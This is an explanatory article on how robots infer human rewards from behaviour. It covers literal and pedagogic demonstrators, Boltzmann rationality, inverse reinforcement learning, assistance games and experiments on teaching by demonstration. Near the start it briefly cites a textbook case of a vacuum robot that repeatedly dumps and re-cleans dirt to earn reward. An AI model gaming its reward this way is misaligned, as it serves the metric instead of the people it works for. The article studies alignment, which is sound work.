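# How a person communicates reward information to a robot, and how the robot should interpret it

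## How a robot can infer what a person wants from what she does

Reward learning is the attempt to have a machine infer a person's goals from her behaviour, so that no programmer has to write them down in full. Programmers can easily get these goals wrong. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example in which a designer rewards a vacuum robot for cleaning up dirt, and the robot's best plan is to dump the same dirt and clean it up again, over and over. Human behaviour is a better guide to what people want, but how the robot should interpret it depends on why the person acted as she did.

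In an example from *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019), a person can reach her destination along a pavement or across some grass. The robot knows that walking on pavement is always acceptable, but not whether walking on grass is. It watches her make one trip along the pavement. How much should this change its belief about grass?

Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 1/2 that grass is acceptable. If it is, the two routes are equally good, and a person who only wants to reach her destination takes each half the time. If it isn't, she always takes the pavement. Out of 200 such walks, 100 would be in places where grass is acceptable, and about 50 of those would be on the pavement. All 100 walks in the other places would be on the pavement too. About 50 of the 150 pavement walks therefore come from places where grass is acceptable, so seeing a person take the pavement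 should lower the robot's probability from 1/2 to 1/3.

Suppose instead that she knows the robot is watching and wants it to learn. If grass were fine, she would have walked on it, because only that route would show the robot that grass is fine. She stayed on the pavement, so the robot's belief that grass is fine should fall to 0.

Milli and Dragan call a person who simply pursues her goal a literal human. A pedagogic human chooses her actions partly for what the robot will learn from them. A literal robot interprets behaviour as if it came from a literal human, and a pragmatic robot, which Milli and Dragan call a "pedagogic robot", interprets it as if the person had chosen it to be informative. If the person had crossed the grass, both robots would have become certain that grass is acceptable. They differ only in how they interpret her not crossing it. Either robot will infer too much or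 too little if it is wrong about which kind of person she is.

### The parts of the model

A state, s, is the situation at a given moment, which in the park is where the person is standing. An action, a, is something she can do in that state. The reward function R(s, a; θ) gives a number for how good that action is for her, and the unknown reward parameter θ determines which reward function is hers. In the park, θ has two possible values, "grass acceptable" and "grass not acceptable". In a kitchen, θ might represent the recipe she wants.

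A person often acts for the sake of later rewards, so the immediate reward doesn't fully explain her choice. The models therefore use the value Q(s, a; θ), the total reward she can expect if she takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. Each step of delay usually multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for a little less.

The robot's belief b(θ) is its set of probabilities over the possible values of θ. When it sees an action, it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

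b_new(θ) = P(a | s, θ) · b(θ) / [sum over all θ′ of P(a | s, θ′) · b(θ′)]

For the literal robot in the park this is (1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/2), which is 1/3 again. The term P(a | s, θ) is the human model, the robot's assumption about how the person's actions depend on her reward function. *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (Ho and Griffiths, 2021) describes this as a forward model, which predicts behaviour from goals. Bayes' rule turns it into an inverse model, which infers goals from behaviour. People make similar inferences from infancy when they watch one another.

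The literal robot's belief that grass is acceptable falls with each pavement walk it observes. After n walks the belief is 1/(1 + 2ⁿ), which is 1/5 after two walks, 1/9 after three and about one in a thousand after ten. This formula assumes that she makes a new choice each time. If she picked a route once and has followed it out of habit ever since, the other nine walks add no information, and the robot is much more confident than it should be.

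### People who make mistakes

The literal human in the park never takes a worse route by accident. Real people do, and most work on reward learning allows for this with the Boltzmann-rational choice rule:

P(a | s, θ) = exp(β · Q(s, a; θ)) / [sum over all actions a′ of exp(β · Q(s, a′; θ))]

Better actions are more likely, and the rationality coefficient β sets how much more likely. As Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, spell out, a β near zero describes someone who picks at random, while a very large β describes someone who picks only among the best actions and chooses evenly when several tie. The original park example is the case of very large β. To see what smaller values do, suppose that walking on forbidden grass costs the person one unit of reward and that the routes are otherwise equal. Starting from 1/2, the literal robot's belief that grass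 is acceptable becomes:

| β | After a walk on the pavement | After a walk on the grass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.91 |
| Very large | 0.33 | 1.00 |

The choice of β matters most when she steps on the grass. If β = 1, the robot treats the step as quite possibly a mistake, but if β = 3, it treats the step as fairly strong evidence that walking on the grass is allowed.

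These numbers depend on what counts as "one unit" of reward. Pitis (2026) points out in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* that doubling every reward and halving β leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, so choices can reveal only the product of β and the rewards. β is therefore meaningless as a measure of how rational a person is until someone fixes the scale of her rewards.

The rule's predictions also depend on how the modeller counts the options. Pitis gives the example of a language model choosing among eleven equally good answers. Ten are paraphrases of one another, and together they get about 91% of the probability. Similarly, if the park has a pavement on each side of the grass and the modeller lists them as separate routes, a literal human who is free to use the grass will take a pavement two times in three. The robot's belief after a pavement walk then falls only to 2/5,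 although her preferences haven't changed. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac avoid this by merging actions with equivalent effects. Pitis suggests choice rules that first group similar options.

A harder problem is that people's mistakes are often not random. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which concerns learning from people's comparisons of model outputs, notes that a single fixed β treats every departure from the best choice as uniform noise. Someone who wrongly believes that the grass is muddy will avoid it every day, and a robot with this human model will infer that she dislikes walking on grass. Psychologists have documented systematic errors in decision-making since the 1970s, but Ho and Griffiths reported in 2021 that there was no up-to-date model of human behaviour that engineers could simply plug into a controller. Pitis still calls the Boltzmann rule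 the default in 2026, and it probably survives largely because it is convenient.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that earns a lot of reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour, assuming that the behaviour is good, or nearly good, at earning that reward. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) set out the problem for behaviour that is exactly optimal. In Bayesian IRL, the robot starts with a prior belief over reward functions and observes a demonstration. It then multiplies the Boltzmann probabilities of the demonstrated actions to get the likelihood for Bayes' rule. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) extends this Bayesian version.

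A robot that has learned from a person's walk that grass is acceptable can plan a route through a different park, where simply copying her walk would be of little use. The largest application of this kind of inference so far seems to be in Google Maps. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how the app's developers fitted a 360-million-parameter model of travellers' route preferences to 110 million trips, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

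Even unlimited data may leave the reward function undetermined. Choices show only how the actions available in a state compare with one another, and many reward functions give the same comparisons. Rawat and Rust state the general form of the ambiguity. Take any function h that assigns a number to each state, and define

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[h(s′)] − h(s)

where s′ is the next state and E is the average over what that state might be. The new reward function pays a bonus on arrival in a state and takes it back on departure, so it leads to exactly the same behaviour as the old one. The two can part company once actions begin to have different consequences, which is awkward, because acting in new circumstances was the reason for learning a reward function at all. Observing the person under varied conditions helps. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two environments can be enough to fix her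 rewards up to a constant, provided that actions have sufficiently different effects in each.

In a park with wet grass, a person who dislikes wet shoes and a person who respects a ban on walking on the grass behave identically until the grass dries. Because of ambiguities like this, Bajgar and colleagues argue that the robot should keep a distribution over reward functions instead of a single best guess, so that it can act cautiously or look for the most informative demonstrations. This has taken a lot of computation, because testing a candidate reward function normally means working out the best behaviour under it. Their method infers the Q values first and derives the rewards from them in one step, which made it possible to run Bayesian IRL on raw images from Atari games.

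### Acting on a belief

The robot must also act on its belief. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a decision problem in which the agent cannot see the whole state and must act on its belief about it. When a robot helps a person, the hidden part of the state is θ. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought over methods for such problems from operations research.

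Suppose the robot is running an errand for her, and crossing the grass is worth 3 to her if grass is acceptable and −2 if it is not, while using the pavement is worth 0. If the robot's belief that grass is acceptable is 1/2, crossing is worth 0.5 on average, so it should cross. After seeing her keep to the pavement, a literal robot has a belief of 1/3. Crossing is then worth −1/3 on average, so the robot should use the pavement too. It might do better to ask her first. There is a 1/3 chance that she will say yes and the robot will gain 3, so asking is worthwhile if the inconvenience to her is less than 1. A pragmatic robot has no reason to ask, because its belief is 0.

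A robot planning in a POMDP weighs asking questions and gathering information in other ways against getting on with the task. Exact planning is usually intractable, because the robot has to consider every belief it might come to hold. The problem is somewhat easier when the person and the robot share the person's reward function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that the two can then act optimally together even if the robot remembers nothing of the past except its current belief about θ.

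### Why it is not enough to watch and infer

IRL does not by itself solve the problem of value alignment, that is, of getting a robot to pursue what people actually want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that watches a person in the morning and infers that she wants coffee. If the robot then adopts her reward function as its own, it will try to get coffee for itself. Its objective should instead always be to maximise reward *for her*, and it should use what it learns about θ only to do that better.

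The other flaw, which is harder to fix, is that IRL assumes the person does the task efficiently, as she would if no robot were there. But making coffee efficiently in front of a passive robot is a poor way to teach it. She would do better to explain the steps, show it where the spare coffee is and warn it about leaving the pot on the heating plate. The robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol does, or make a bad first cup under her guidance. None of this fits the standard IRL framework, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed the assistance game, in which the person and the robot share a reward function that only she knows at the start.

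If she may be teaching, the robot needs a different human model. In Milli and Dragan's basic version, a pedagogic human chooses each demonstration with probability proportional to the belief in the true θ that it would produce in a literal robot. In the park, when grass is acceptable, walking on it would make that belief 1 and keeping to the pavement would make it 1/3, so she chooses the grass 3/4 of the time. If a pragmatic robot expects this and sees her on the pavement, its belief that grass is acceptable falls to (1/4) / (1/4 + 1) = 1/5. The drop to 0 in the original example requires a person who always picks the most informative route, which Milli and Dragan consider unrealistic as a general assumption about people.

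So before the robot can learn from a person's walk along a pavement, it has to make three judgements about her, each of which changes P(a | s, θ).

Everything above assumes that the person knows her own reward, θ, but she may be new to the park and still finding out whether she likes walking on grass. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) observes that earlier work on imperfect human behaviour assumes the person's policy stays fixed over time, whereas the policy of someone who is still learning changes.

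The robot must also judge whether she means to inform it. People often make this clear to one another, for instance by deliberately catching someone's eye before showing them something. Ho and Griffiths suggest that formal models of how people recognise when someone means to inform them could be a starting point for robots.

The robot also has to know what kind of signal she is using. She might walk the route herself, say which of two routes she prefers, or push the robot back onto the path. To learn from a walk, the robot has to compare it with the other routes she could have taken. To learn from a push, it has to consider what it was doing when she pushed.

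## Why efficient behaviour is not the best demonstration

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues formalized their point about efficient coffee-making as a theorem about the assistance game, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). Many papers still use that name.

### The assistance game

An assistance game has two players, a person and a robot, and these parts:

| Part | Meaning |
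| --- | --- |
| S | The possible states of the world |
| A_H and A_R | The actions open to the person and to the robot |
| T | The probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions |
| Θ | The possible values of the reward parameter θ |
| R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) | The reward, which is the same for both players |
| P₀ | The probability of each combination of starting state and θ |
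| γ | The discount factor |

The game starts with a state and a value of θ drawn from P₀. Both players know P₀, but only the person sees θ, which stays fixed throughout the game. At each step both players see the state, choose their actions and see what the other did. Both then receive the reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), and the world moves to its next state.

The robot receives this reward but cannot observe it. Its policy can depend only on past states and actions, so her behaviour is its only evidence about θ. If it could observe the rewards, it could often work out θ by trying different actions and seeing what reward each one earned.

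The best pair of policies is the one with the highest expected total of discounted rewards. Because the reward is shared, the person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, though the definition mentions neither. The person's action affects the total directly, through the reward it earns now, and indirectly, through what the robot does after seeing it. If she spends a minute this morning showing the robot where she keeps the spare coffee, she gets the minute back when the jar runs out and the robot knows where to look. The robot can earn her reward reliably only if it finds out what she wants, so it has a reason to watch her closely and ask questions.

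Both incentives depend on treating the person as a player. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast their game with an earlier model of assistance by Fern and colleagues (2014), which treats her as part of the robot's environment. A robot in that model can infer her goal and help, but she never adapts to the robot, so the model cannot represent her reason to teach. Research on optimal teaching instead makes fast learning the goal, whereas in an assistance game learning matters only to the extent that it increases reward.

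A person only needs to teach a robot the preferences that affect what it will do. In an interview with Filan (2021), Hadfield-Menell gave the example of a robot whose only abilities relate to designing computer chips. It does best to learn what the person wants from a chip, even if it could in principle learn her other preferences, because they wouldn't change what it does.

The game also differs from the economic problem of how an employer should set incentives for an employee who has his own desires. The robot in an assistance game has no desires of its own, and it can go wrong only because it doesn't know θ.

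### Why the robot needs to remember only its belief

Finding the best pair of policies can be very hard when two cooperating players each have private information, because each may need a belief about what the other has seen and what the other believes. The general problem, called a decentralised POMDP, is NEXP-complete, and known algorithms can take time that grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem.

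In an assistance game, however, the person learns one private fact at the start and the robot never learns any. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to replace the two players with a single imaginary coordinator, who sees everything both players can see but does not see θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the person a decision rule, which lists one action for each possible θ. In the park, the rule might be "if grass is acceptable, walk on the grass; if not, take the pavement". She takes the action listed for her own θ, and the coordinator sees that action and updates its belief about θ.

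The coordinator has to solve an ordinary POMDP. Its hidden state is the pair (s, θ), so there are |S| × |Θ| hidden states, and it does not need to track beliefs about beliefs. The coordinator can issue instructions that match any pair of separate policies, so it can achieve anything the two players can, and the reverse is also true.

In any POMDP, the best action depends on the past only through the current belief. The coordinator and the robot have seen the same things, so they hold the same belief. The robot can therefore discard the history and keep only the current state and b(θ). The person needs those two things and θ, and she can work out the robot's belief because she has seen everything it has.

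The robot can update its belief correctly only if it knows which decision rule she is following. In the park example, the same walk along the pavement can leave the robot with a belief of 1/3 or 0, depending on how she chooses her route. The coordinator doesn't have this problem because it wrote the rule.

The coordinator's problem is still large because it must choose among whole decision rules. With four possible actions for each player and two possible recipes, it has 4 × 4² = 64 options at every step. With ten recipes, it has about four million. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a way to avoid searching through them all.

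### A learning phase and a deployment phase

In apprenticeship learning, a person demonstrates a task and the robot later does a similar task on its own. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this as an assistance game. The person and the robot take turns acting in a learning phase, followed by a deployment phase in which only the robot acts and it gets no more information about θ.

In the second phase, the robot has some belief about θ, and it should act as if the reward function were the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by that belief. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) gives a short proof. A policy determines how often the robot will be in each state, with later visits counting for less. The policy's value is the sum, over all states, of these discounted visits multiplied by the reward in that state. For a fixed policy, the visits don't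 depend on the rewards, so averaging the policy's value over the belief gives the same result as averaging the rewards first. A policy that is best for the average reward function therefore also has the highest average value.

The action with the highest expected reward can differ from the best action under the most probable θ. In the park errand, crossing the grass was worth 3 if grass was acceptable and −2 if it was not. Suppose the robot believes with probability 0.45 that grass is acceptable. Under the most probable θ, it should keep to the pavement. But crossing is worth 0.45 × 3 − 0.55 × 2 = 0.25 on average, so it should cross. This assumes the robot has nobody left to ask.

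Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state the result in terms of the average θ. Using the average θ is equivalent to averaging the rewards when the reward is proportional to θ, or is a weighted sum with θ as the weights, as in both of their examples. If θ stands for a recipe, the robot has to average the rewards, because a sandwich recipe and a soup recipe can't be averaged.

If the person acts as an expert in the learning phase, she takes whatever action earns her the most on her own turn. The robot's best response, the policy that earns the most given this fixed behaviour, is to run IRL on her actions and then act on the average reward it infers. So IRL is the right way to learn from someone who behaves as IRL assumes. This does not show whether she has any reason to behave that way once she knows the robot is running IRL.

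### Paperclips and staples

A game with two moves shows why efficient behaviour is not the best demonstration. A person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is a number between 0 and 1. The robot initially treats every value of θ as equally likely.

She moves first and makes two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The robot sees her choice and then makes 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips. Making both kinds produces more items in total, so 50 of each is the best choice when she values the two about equally (θ between 4/9 and 5/9).

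An expert makes two staples if θ is below 1/2 and two paperclips if it is above. She is willing to make one of each only if θ is exactly 1/2, when all three choices earn her the same. A robot that expects an expert will therefore respond as follows:

- If she makes two staples, θ could be anything below 1/2, with an average of 1/4. Ninety staples are worth 67.5 at that average and 50 of each are worth 50, so the robot makes 90 staples.
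- If she makes one of each, the robot concludes that θ is 1/2. It makes 50 of each, worth 50, because 90 of either kind would be worth only 45.
- If she makes two paperclips, it makes 90 paperclips.

Once she can predict these responses, her choice is really between totals. Two staples lead to 92 staples altogether, worth 92(1 − θ). Two paperclips lead to 92 paperclips, worth 92θ. One of each leads to 51 of each, which are worth 51 whatever θ is. She should switch from two staples to one of each at the point where

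92(1 − θ) = 51, which gives θ = 41/92, or about 0.446.

By symmetry, she should switch to two paperclips at 51/92, or about 0.554. Between these two points, she should make one of each.

When θ = 0.49, she prefers staples very slightly. Making two staples would earn her 1.02 on her own turn and making one of each earns her 1, so she gives up 0.02 by making one of each. But two staples would lead the robot to make 90 more, worth 45.9 to her, while one of each leads it to make 50 of each, worth 50. She therefore gains 4.1 on the robot's turn. If only the robot's turn counted, she would switch from two staples to one of each at θ = 4/9 (about 0.444). The small loss on her own turn moves the switching point to 0.446.

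This proves the theorem. Write π_E for the expert policy and br(π) for the best response to a policy π. Then there are apprenticeship games in which

br(br(π_E)) ≠ π_E.

Even when the robot interprets everything the person does as expert behaviour, acting like an expert is not necessarily her best choice.

In this example, the robot sees one of each and wrongly becomes certain that θ is 1/2, when it is 0.49. It still makes the right things, because 50 of each is the best choice for both values. If it learned that she is teaching, it would conclude only that θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92. Its average estimate of θ would still be 1/2, so it would still make 50 of each. Its responses to the other two choices would not change either, so her policy and the robot's are best responses to each other.

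The theorem says only that such games exist, and in this one teaching is worth rather little. These are the average totals over all values of θ, for a robot that responds as well as it can to each way of choosing:

| When the person makes one of each | Average total reward |
| --- | --- |
| Only if θ is exactly 1/2 (expert) | 69.00 |
| If θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (best response) | 69.27 |
| If θ is between 1/3 and 2/3 | 68.11 |

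If the robot knew θ from the start, the average would be 69.28, so her best response captures nearly all of the available gain. That gain is small because the robot can already learn most of what it needs from an expert's choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the thirds in the last row to illustrate how the robot computes an average. They also show that a person can signal too much. If she makes one of each at θ = 0.35, she gets 51 of each, worth 51. She would do better to ignore the robot and follow her plain preference for staples, which would bring her 92 staples worth 59.8.

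Here, the action that teaches the robot more earns the person slightly less reward. In the games studied by Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, however, the person can signal any goal without giving up any reward.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to choose demonstrations for what the robot will learn from them. *Showing versus Doing* reports experiments in which people asked to teach chose demonstrations this way. This is awkward for an engineer whose robot assumes expert demonstrations, because users have more reason to violate that assumption the better they understand the robot.

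### Choosing an instructive demonstration

With three possible actions on each side, it is easy to check every option. A robot moving around a map has far too many possible paths to check, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived an approximate rule for the case where the reward is a weighted sum of features. A feature is a measurable property of a state, such as how close it is to a certain place, and θ is the vector of feature weights. The feature counts φ(τ) of a path τ are the totals of each feature along it, so the path's total reward is φ(τ) · θ.

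A robot running this kind of IRL looks for weights under which it would have expected the feature counts it saw, and then behaves so as to produce similar counts. The person should therefore show it representative counts. Let φ_θ be the average counts that the robot would expect to see if it knew the true θ. The rule is to choose the path that maximises

φ(τ) · θ − η · ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

The first term is the reward the path earns. The second is a penalty that grows with the squared distance between the path's counts and the representative ones. The number η sets how much reward she will give up to be informative, and with η = 0 the rule gives the expert's path. Ideally the penalty would be the robot's later regret, the reward it loses because it doesn't know θ. Computing that for every path would take too long, so the rule uses squared distance instead.

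Suppose a person has ten minutes in the park. A minute on the bench by the pond is worth 1 to her and a minute on the bench under the trees is worth 0.8. Ignore the walk between them. An expert spends all ten minutes by the pond. If the robot expects her to choose afresh each minute by the Boltzmann rule with β = 2, it would expect about six minutes by the pond and four under the trees. With η = 0.05, three ways of spending the time compare like this:

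| Minutes by the pond, under the trees | Reward | Penalty | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10, 0 | 10.0 | 1.6 | 8.4 |
| 7, 3 | 9.4 | 0.1 | 9.3 |
| 6, 4 | 9.2 | 0.0 | 9.2 |

The rule gives seven minutes by the pond and three by the trees. From that demonstration, the robot's best-fitting estimate is that the pond is better by about 0.42 a minute. The true difference is 0.2, so the estimate is too high, but the robot has learned that the trees are a decent second choice. This matters when it has to find her a seat and the bench by the pond is taken. If she had spent all ten minutes by the pond, the best-fitting difference would be infinitely large, and only the robot's prior would hold its estimate down.

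Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated grid. For the first half of each game, the demonstrator moved from the middle of the map while the robot watched. The robot then started from a random position and acted alone. There were 3 or 10 features, each measuring closeness to a different point on the map, and the demonstrator could like or dislike being near each point. The robot used maximum-entropy IRL, which assumes that people choose whole paths by a Boltzmann rule.

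They drew 500 sets of weights at random for each number of features and tried both kinds of demonstration on every set. An example in the paper shows the difference between them. The expert goes straight to the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns where that spot is and little else. The instructive demonstrator visits both of the good areas on the map. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, gives the averages, on which lower numbers are better:

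| Measure | 3 features: expert | 3 features: instructive | 10 features: expert | 10 features: instructive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regret of the robot's policy | 11.3 | 0.2 | 16.1 | 4.3 |
| Error in the paths the robot would expect (KL divergence) | 5.53 | 0.1 | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| Distance between inferred and true rewards | 9.7 | 1.0 | 15.3 | 13.3 |

Instructive demonstrations did better than efficient ones on all three measures. With 3 features, they almost eliminated the regret. With 10 features, they cut it by about three quarters, although the inferred rewards were hardly any closer to the true ones. A single path can't convey ten weights accurately, but the robot seems to have learned enough about the weights that affected its behaviour.

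The robot used the same learning method in both conditions, and that method did not account for the possibility that someone might be teaching it. All of the improvement came from the demonstrator, so a literal robot can benefit a great deal from a pedagogic human.

How much the robot benefits depends on how rational it expects the person to be. In a follow-up simulation, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied the parameter of maximum-entropy IRL that plays the role of β, and regret was lowest when the robot expected a moderately noisy person. In the bench example, if β is close to 0, the robot expects her to spend five minutes on each bench whatever she prefers, so it learns nothing from what she does. If β is very large, it expects ten minutes by the pond whether the pond is better by 0.2 or by 0.8, so it can't tell which is true when she spends ten minutes there. At intermediate values,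 it expects different behaviour for different preferences, so she can signal her preference by how she divides her time.

All of these demonstrators were simulated. The program that chose the instructive paths had access to the true weights, the features and the robot's learning method. A person steering a robot by hand knows her preferences less exactly and may have only a vague idea of how it learns, so she probably could not achieve the full drop from 11.3 to 0.2.

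### Agreeing on what an action means

The coordinator assigns both players their policies before the person sees θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state that these policies are the best the two could do with perfect coordination beforehand, but that nobody can program a person to follow her part. Without a coordinator, the two might settle on policies that are best responses to each other but still do worse than they could.

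Hadfield-Menell proves this with an example. A robot will later have to choose between a region with lava and one without. The person either likes lava or dislikes it just as strongly, and the robot thinks the two equally likely. On the map where she gives her demonstration, lava doesn't affect her reward and several routes are equally good. If she picks one of them at random, her route carries no information about whether she likes lava, so the robot can do no better than toss a coin. If the robot will toss a coin whatever she does, she gains nothing by choosing her route more carefully, so neither can improve the result by changing strategy alone.

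They would do better with a code in which the left-hand route means that she likes lava and the right-hand route means that she doesn't. She loses nothing by using it, and the robot always chooses correctly. But the reverse code works equally well, and if she uses one while the robot assumes the other, the robot will take her to the lava exactly when she dislikes it.

In the interview with Filan, Hadfield-Menell described this as a trade-off between information and robustness. If a person and a robot agreed on a code, she could spell out her whole reward function in binary through her movements in a maze, but if they read the code differently, there would be no limit on how badly the robot might behave. She would also have to communicate the code first, which he called a "preference specification specification problem". Ordinary demonstration conveys less information but relies only on people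 being roughly able to do what they want, and their worst mistakes are usually their rarest. Making one paperclip and one staple is much closer to ordinary demonstration than to a code. It is a natural choice for someone who values the two about equally, and the robot in that example responds correctly without knowing that she is teaching.

Hadfield-Menell also suggested that the best pair of policies can be useful even if no one follows it. If part of the person's goal would stay hidden from the robot even under perfect coordination, then nothing either of them does in that setting can reveal it, and the robot needs more interaction with her before deployment.

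Players who meet repeatedly might learn to coordinate through practice. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a game in which each round brings a new θ that only the person sees. The person acts, the robot responds, and the robot then sees the reward, which it does not in the original game. With ten possible values of θ and four actions for each player, even a single round has 4¹⁴, or about 268 million, possible pairs of policies.

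In their solution, she works out a good joint plan from the rounds so far and plays her half of it. The robot learns by trial and error how best to respond to each of her actions, and she changes her plan only rarely so that it has time to catch up. Over many rounds, the pair's average reward per round approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have received. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage in every game unless RP and NP, two classes of computational problem that most computer scientists believe to be different, are the same.

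This goes faster if the person and the robot start with a shared table that translates sequences of her actions into policies for the robot. Halving the guaranteed gap from the 63% mark then takes about four times as many rounds, compared with about sixteen times as many without the table. Either way, the guarantee requires the person to run an algorithm too, and to stick to her half of the plan while the robot is still making mistakes.

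## How people act when they mean to teach

The person in an assistance game has a reason to teach, but real people may not teach in the way that is optimal in the game. Psychologists modelled teaching before the assistance game existed. *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) described a teacher who knows a concept and picks examples of it to help a learner. Later work turned this into a model of demonstration and compared it with what people do.

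### Choosing examples

Suppose someone wants to teach what an even number is with three examples. *Showing versus Doing* compares 2, 2, 2 with 2, 18, 202. Both sets are correct, and random draws from a fixed list of even numbers, with repeats allowed, would produce them equally often. But a learner who sees 2, 2, 2 will probably conclude that "even number" means the number 2.

How far she goes wrong depends on where she thinks the examples came from. Shafto and colleagues separate two assumptions that earlier models of learning made. Under weak sampling, someone picks objects at random from everything there is and then labels them as fitting the concept or not. Under strong sampling, someone picks at random from the things that fit. Say the learner is choosing between "the number 2", "even numbers up to 202" and "all whole numbers up to 202", and finds them equally likely at the start. Her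 belief in "even numbers" then becomes:

| The learner's assumption | After 2, 2, 2 | After 2, 18, 202 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak sampling | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Strong sampling | About one in a million | 8/9 |

Under strong sampling, 2, 2, 2 would be a huge coincidence if the examples were drawn from all 101 even numbers. The examples 2, 18, 202 are eight times as likely when drawn from the 101 even numbers as when drawn from all 202 whole numbers.

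Neither assumption describes a teacher, who picks examples for the effect they will have on the learner. In the model, she picks examples d for a concept h with probability

P_teacher(d | h) = P_learner(h | d)^α / [sum over all d′ of P_learner(h | d′)^α]

The best examples rule out the concepts a learner might confuse with the right one. The parameter α sets how strongly the teacher prefers the best examples. At α = 0 she picks a set of examples at random. At α = 1 she picks each set with probability proportional to how strongly it would make the learner believe the right concept. As α grows, she gets closer to always picking the best set.

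The two versions of the park example differ only in α. When grass is acceptable, a teacher with α = 1 walks on it 3/4 of the time, as in Milli and Dragan's basic version. With α = 2 she walks on it 9/10 of the time, and with a very large α she always does, as in their original example.

A learner who knows that a helpful teacher chose the examples can draw stronger conclusions from them. Shafto and colleagues tested both teaching and learning with "teaching games", in which participants either chose examples of a concept they knew or worked out a concept from a teacher's examples. Their model fitted people's choices and inferences well, whether the concept was defined by a rule, a typical case or a causal structure.

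### From examples to demonstrations

Someone cooking a chicken for her own dinner washes her hands after touching the raw meat. If she is teaching a beginner, she might make sure the beginner sees her do it. *Showing versus Doing* (2016) models this by treating a whole path of actions τ as an example and the reward parameter θ as the concept. The model has three steps, and the first two are the same as in Bayesian IRL.

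*Doing.* The probability of a literal human's path is the product of the Boltzmann probabilities of her actions:

P_doing(τ | θ) = [product over the steps of τ] P(a | s, θ)

*Observing.* An observer who takes her for a literal human applies Bayes' rule to the path:

P_observing(θ | τ) = P_doing(τ | θ) · b(θ) / [sum over all θ′ of P_doing(τ | θ′) · b(θ′)]

*Showing.* A pedagogic human favours paths from which that observer would infer the true θ:

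P_showing(τ | θ) = P_observing(θ | τ)^α / [sum over all τ′ of P_observing(θ | τ′)^α]

Suppose a person's goal lies up and to the right, and a rival goal lies directly to the right. If she is only doing the task, she goes up first half the time and right first half the time. Suppose also that someone heading for the rival goal would take the right-first path to her goal by mistake 4% of the time, and the up-first path 1% of the time. With equal priors, the observer's belief in her true goal is 0.5/0.54, or 93%, after the right-first path and 0.5/0.51, or 98%, after the up-first path.

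A person who means to show her goal should therefore go up first. With α = 1 and only these two paths to choose from, she does so only 51% of the time, because both paths end at the goal and so reveal it. With α = 20, she does so about 76% of the time. An appendix to the paper proves that, in a small grid with two goals, she always prefers the outer path. That path is always better evidence of her goal, because it is at least as likely as the inner one if she wants the goal it reaches and less likely if she wants the other goal.

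The showing model predicts how people teach entirely from what a literal human, someone who isn't trying to teach, would do. On Hadfield-Menell's lava map, a literal human's route carries no information about whether she likes lava, so the model doesn't favour any route and can't produce a code in which particular routes signal her preference.

### Showing where a goal is

The first experiment in *Showing versus Doing* used a grid with three possible goals. The experimenters recruited 60 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and analysed the data of 59. Participants first practised finding the reward themselves. On each trial after that, they knew where it was. People in the "do" group earned a bonus for reaching the reward. People in the "show" group earned a bonus based on how well a partner who did not know its location performed after seeing their moves.

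For two of the goals, the model predicted that people who were showing would enter the goal in one particular way more often than people in the "do" group. They entered that way in 1.82 of 3 trials on average, compared with 1.05 in the "do" group. Reaching the goal already revealed it, so the people who were showing added information that their partners hardly needed. They also chose the less informative entry fairly often, which fits a moderate α better than a very large one.

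The model predicted no difference for the third goal, but the "show" group swerved more often on the way to it, changing direction more than once (in 0.83 trials on average, against 0.26). The experimenters suggest that people swerved so that their last direct move towards the goal would stand out. They looked for this pattern only after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

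### Showing which tiles are safe

A person can easily show a goal by going to it. In the second experiment, people had to convey which tile colours were dangerous, which an efficient path might never reveal. They crossed a grid to a yellow tile worth 10 points. White tiles were always safe. Orange, purple and blue could each be either safe (0 points) or dangerous (minus 2 points), which made eight possible reward functions. The experimenters recruited 60 people and analysed data from 58, half of them in each group.

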